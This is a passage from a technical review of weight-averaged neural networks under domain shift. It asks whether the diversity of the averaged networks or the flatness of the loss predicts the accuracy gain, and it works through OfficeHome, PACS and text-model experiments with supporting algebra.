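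One experiment used sets of two to nine networks trained on three OfficeHome domains and tested on the fourth, Art. Some sets came from a single run, with a checkpoint every 50 batches, and others from separate runs. The gain, which is the accuracy of the weight average minus the mean accuracy of its members, rose with the members' diversity, measured by ratio-error. The line fitted to gain against ratio-error was steeper for larger sets, with a slope of 0.297 at nine members. If accuracy is a fraction of the test images, an increase of 0.1 in ratio-error at nine members goes with about three percentage points of extra gain.

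A second measure, which compares how two networks' internal features group the same images, gave a slope of 0.179 at nine members. The two measures have different units, so comparing their slopes does not show which one predicts better. The increase with the number of members fits the factor $(M-1)/M$ in Lemma 3.

### How much of the link is arithmetic

Ramé and colleagues measure the gain over the mean member. For a prediction ensemble with squared error, this gain equals the spread of the predictions by the Krogh-Vedelsby identity, so diversity and gain are the same quantity. Rojas and Alvarez-Melis object that the identity contains the spread around the ensemble's prediction, which differs from the diversity between pairs of members. For squared distances, however, the mean squared distance from the average of $M$ members is always $\frac{M-1}{2M}$ times the mean squared distance between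 pairs. Outputs of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 have a mean squared distance between pairs of 0.18, and a third of this is 0.06, the spread calculated for the same outputs earlier. The objection does hold for ratio-error, which is a ratio of counts.

Classification accuracy leaves more room for the data to matter. Suppose an average of two networks keeps their answer wherever both are right or both are wrong, and is right on a fraction $q$ of the images where only one of them is. If that happens on a share $D$ of the images, the gain over the mean member is

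$$\left(q-\tfrac12\right)D.$$

In the example with 100 images, the members have a mean accuracy of 60%. An average that gets 13 of the 20 disputed images right scores 63%, a gain of three points. The gain is proportional to $D$ when $q$ is fixed, so a positive slope shows only that the average agrees with the correct member more than half the time, not that diversity causes accuracy under domain shift.

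Ratio-error also mixes diversity with accuracy. For two networks with independent errors and the same error rate $e$, it equals $2(1-e)/e$.

| Error rate of each network | Images that only one gets wrong | Images that both get wrong | Ratio-error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 48% | 16% | 3 |
| 20% | 32% | 4% | 8 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 0.25% | 38 |

The errors are independent in every row. As the networks improve, ratio-error rises but the share of images on which only one network is wrong falls, so these two common measures of diversity would rank the pairs in opposite orders.

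Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, examined this entanglement in a different setting, majority votes among 30 language models on a multiple-choice test. He uses an exact identity for any pair:

$$1-\text{mean accuracy}=\text{share both get wrong}+\tfrac12\,\text{share only one gets wrong}.$$

At a fixed mean accuracy, more disagreement necessarily means fewer shared errors. Kim's data included 31,900 sets of two to four models. In sets of three, one simple diversity measure, the share of questions that a pair of models do not both get right, had a rank correlation of 0.991 with the mean error rate, so it was measuring how weak the models were.

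Kim compared each vote with the best member instead of the average one, and the vote won in only 9.98% of the sets of three. When he chose the best member on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, the figure rose to 18.71%. Greater disagreement went with a smaller gain until he controlled for the members' accuracy. After that control, a modest effect of shared errors remained, with more of them leading to a smaller gain. Language models of very different quality are a harder test than 20 fine-tuned copies of one ResNet-50, and a vote is not a weight average, but the choice of baseline matters for DiWA too.

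### One run against many

Ramé and colleagues also compared 60 networks from separate runs with 60 checkpoints of one good run. They ranked each group by validation accuracy and averaged the best $M$ networks, raising $M$ from 1 to 60. Both averages started at the same target accuracy and improved as $M$ grew, but the average over separate runs improved more. Pairs from separate runs also had higher ratio-error than pairs from one run.

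Diversity correctly predicted the better average here, but separate runs also differ from checkpoints in other ways. They have different hyperparameters, so their average does not depend on one run's settings, and together they take 60 times as much training. Their weights also spread more widely around the shared region, which should locate the centre better under the flatness account. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for averaging separate runs than for diversity as the reason it works better.

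Three details of the evidence also limit its use as a forecast. The main figures for ratio-error come from one target domain, Art, although Ramé and colleagues ran a similar analysis on PACS. They also counted errors using the target labels, and someone with those labels could measure the accuracy of each average directly. The regressions mix sets from one run with sets from separate runs, so part of the slope may come from the general difference between the two kinds of set.

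Diversity does not predict the gain when the models are too far apart to average, as happens with different initial last layers or extreme hyperparameters. Training on different splits of the source data also raised diversity, but those models could still be averaged. Ranking by diversity alone would count all three changes as improvements.

### Choosing members by diversity

In *Understanding the Role of Functional Diversity in Weight-Ensembling*, Rojas and Alvarez-Melis (2024) used diversity to choose which networks to average. They fine-tuned 40 ResNet-50 networks in each of ten trials for each of the four OfficeHome target domains. Every method began with the network that had the best source validation accuracy. The usual greedy rule considers each remaining network only once. Their "greedier" rule tries all the remaining networks at every step and adds the one that raises validation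 accuracy most. A third rule considers the most diverse candidates first and adds the first one that improves validation accuracy, with diversity measured by the ratio-error between each candidate and the current average on source data.

The greedier rule improved fastest, and in its first four steps it tended to choose networks that were more diverse than a random pick, although it did not use diversity as a criterion. The ordinary greedy rule chose networks that were less diverse than a random pick in its first seven steps. These results suggest that diversity is a useful sign of a good addition, but the rule that selected for diversity directly, and had the most diverse members, was less accurate than the greedier rule on source validation data. Its final accuracy on the target domains was also lower, though its confidence interval just reached the greedier rule's accuracy.

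Distance in weight space did about as well as diversity. The greedier rule's early choices were even more unusual in their distance from the current average than in their ratio-error, and a version of the third rule that ranked by distance performed much like the one that ranked by diversity. This fits the idea that averaging works by sampling well-separated points in one region, and it means we cannot attribute the gain specifically to differences in errors from this experiment.

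Rojas and Alvarez-Melis also describe a 2023 study by Abe and colleagues, who trained prediction ensembles of deep networks with an explicit reward for diversity. The reward raised the bias of the individual members, which harmed the ensembles both with and without a distribution shift. When networks are already accurate, making their predictions more diverse often means making more of them wrong.

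The model-soup results seem to show that an average adds robustness beyond what a better single network would have, because the uniform average beat the best single network on the shifted sets despite being slightly worse on ImageNet. But Wortsman and colleagues chose that single network for its ImageNet accuracy, and the analysis by Andriushchenko and colleagues implies that some networks in the same pool, those trained with low learning rates, had higher accuracy on the shifted sets than their ImageNet scores would suggest. A fairer control would compare the average with single networks of equal ImageNet accuracy. On PACS, SAM nearly matched SWAD on held-out source images but not on the target, so in that case averaging did add robustness that source accuracy does not reveal.

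### Members that disagree without a measurable gain

Disagreement also produced no clear gain in an experiment with a small text model. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, Khan, Navin Kumar R and Akhil P (2026) fine-tuned four copies of Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text in one pass. They used the same recipe with different random seeds, then averaged the weights of every subset of the copies. Two copies disagreed on 9.5% of all test decisions.

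| Members averaged | Mean accuracy of members | Accuracy of average | Gain in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two seeds, plain recipe | 92.1 | 92.5 | 0.4 (−0.2 to 0.9) |
| Three seeds, plain recipe | 92.1 | 93.0 | 0.8 (0.0 to 1.6) |
| Four seeds, plain recipe | 92.1 | 92.5 | 0.3 (−0.6 to 1.3) |
| Two seeds, recipe with altered option names | 92.6 | 93.7 | 1.1 (0.6 to 1.7) |

The table covers 743 English questions. On 322 questions in other languages, the pairs from the plain recipe gained 0.5 points, again with an interval that included zero. The gain over both sets together was about 0.4 points. If exactly one member were right in every disagreement, always siding with that member would have gained 4.75 points at the 9.5% disagreement rate. Under the same assumption, the formula $(q-\frac12)D$ implies that the averages sided with the correct member in only about 55% of the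 disputed cases.

Khan and colleagues trained the model in the last row on extra copies of some questions with rewritten option names, and its pairs of seeds gained 1.1 points, with an interval well above zero. Models that differ only in seed can therefore produce a gain. The plain recipe's gain might also be real but too small to detect with 743 questions, where a few answers move the result by half a point. Changing only the seed produces less variety than DiWA's differences in hyperparameters. The experiment shows that visible disagreement can yield almost nothing, but it is weak evidence about domain shift because the questions came from the same generator as the training data.

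### Forecasting from source data alone

Sharpness can be computed from the training data and weights alone, so it can be used to forecast the gain. Diversity can be used this way only if it is measured from errors on source validation images, and accurate networks make few such errors. In PACS, the validation split of three source domains has about 1,500 images on average, and ERM classifies 96.6% of held-out source images correctly, so each network makes about 50 mistakes. A ratio computed from the overlap of two such sets of mistakes is noisy, and most of the disagreement that matters may appear only on an unseen domain such as sketches.

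The source validation accuracy of the averaged network is a simpler predictor than flatness or diversity, and it takes little work to compute once the members exist. The greedier rule of Rojas and Alvarez-Melis relies on it and did at least as well as choosing by diversity. Arpit and colleagues found that validation accuracy tracked target accuracy much better for averaged networks than for ordinary ones, so it is a stronger predictor for averages than it was for the single networks of Nakai and colleagues.

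A direct comparison would measure the flatness of many weight averages and the diversity of their members on source data, then check which better predicts target accuracy after accounting for validation accuracy. None of these studies did this. Nakai and colleagues measured flatness for single networks, and Rojas and Alvarez-Melis measured diversity for averages.

Flatness and diversity are not independent, which would complicate a comparison of how well each predicts the gain. Suppose the outputs change linearly with the weights and the loss is squared error. Let $C$ be the covariance of the final weights over independent runs and $H$ the Hessian of the loss on some dataset. The variance of the runs' predictions on that dataset is then $\frac12\operatorname{tr}(HC)$, and averaging $M$ runs removes a fraction $(M-1)/M$ of it. For a given spread of weights, a flatter region therefore means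 less diversity and a smaller gain over the individual runs, even if every run is better. The bound of Peng and colleagues similarly pairs the spread of the weights with curvature.

The formula also shows how flatness and diversity measured on source data can both fail to predict a large gain. Suppose runs vary with variance 0.01 along a direction whose curvature is 0.04 on the source and 4 on the target. This variation adds 0.0002 to the source loss and 0.02 to the target loss. The region looks flat and the runs look alike on source data, but averaging removes a hundred times as much error on the target. Unlabelled target images would be enough to reveal the variation, because the variance of predictions does not depend on the labels.
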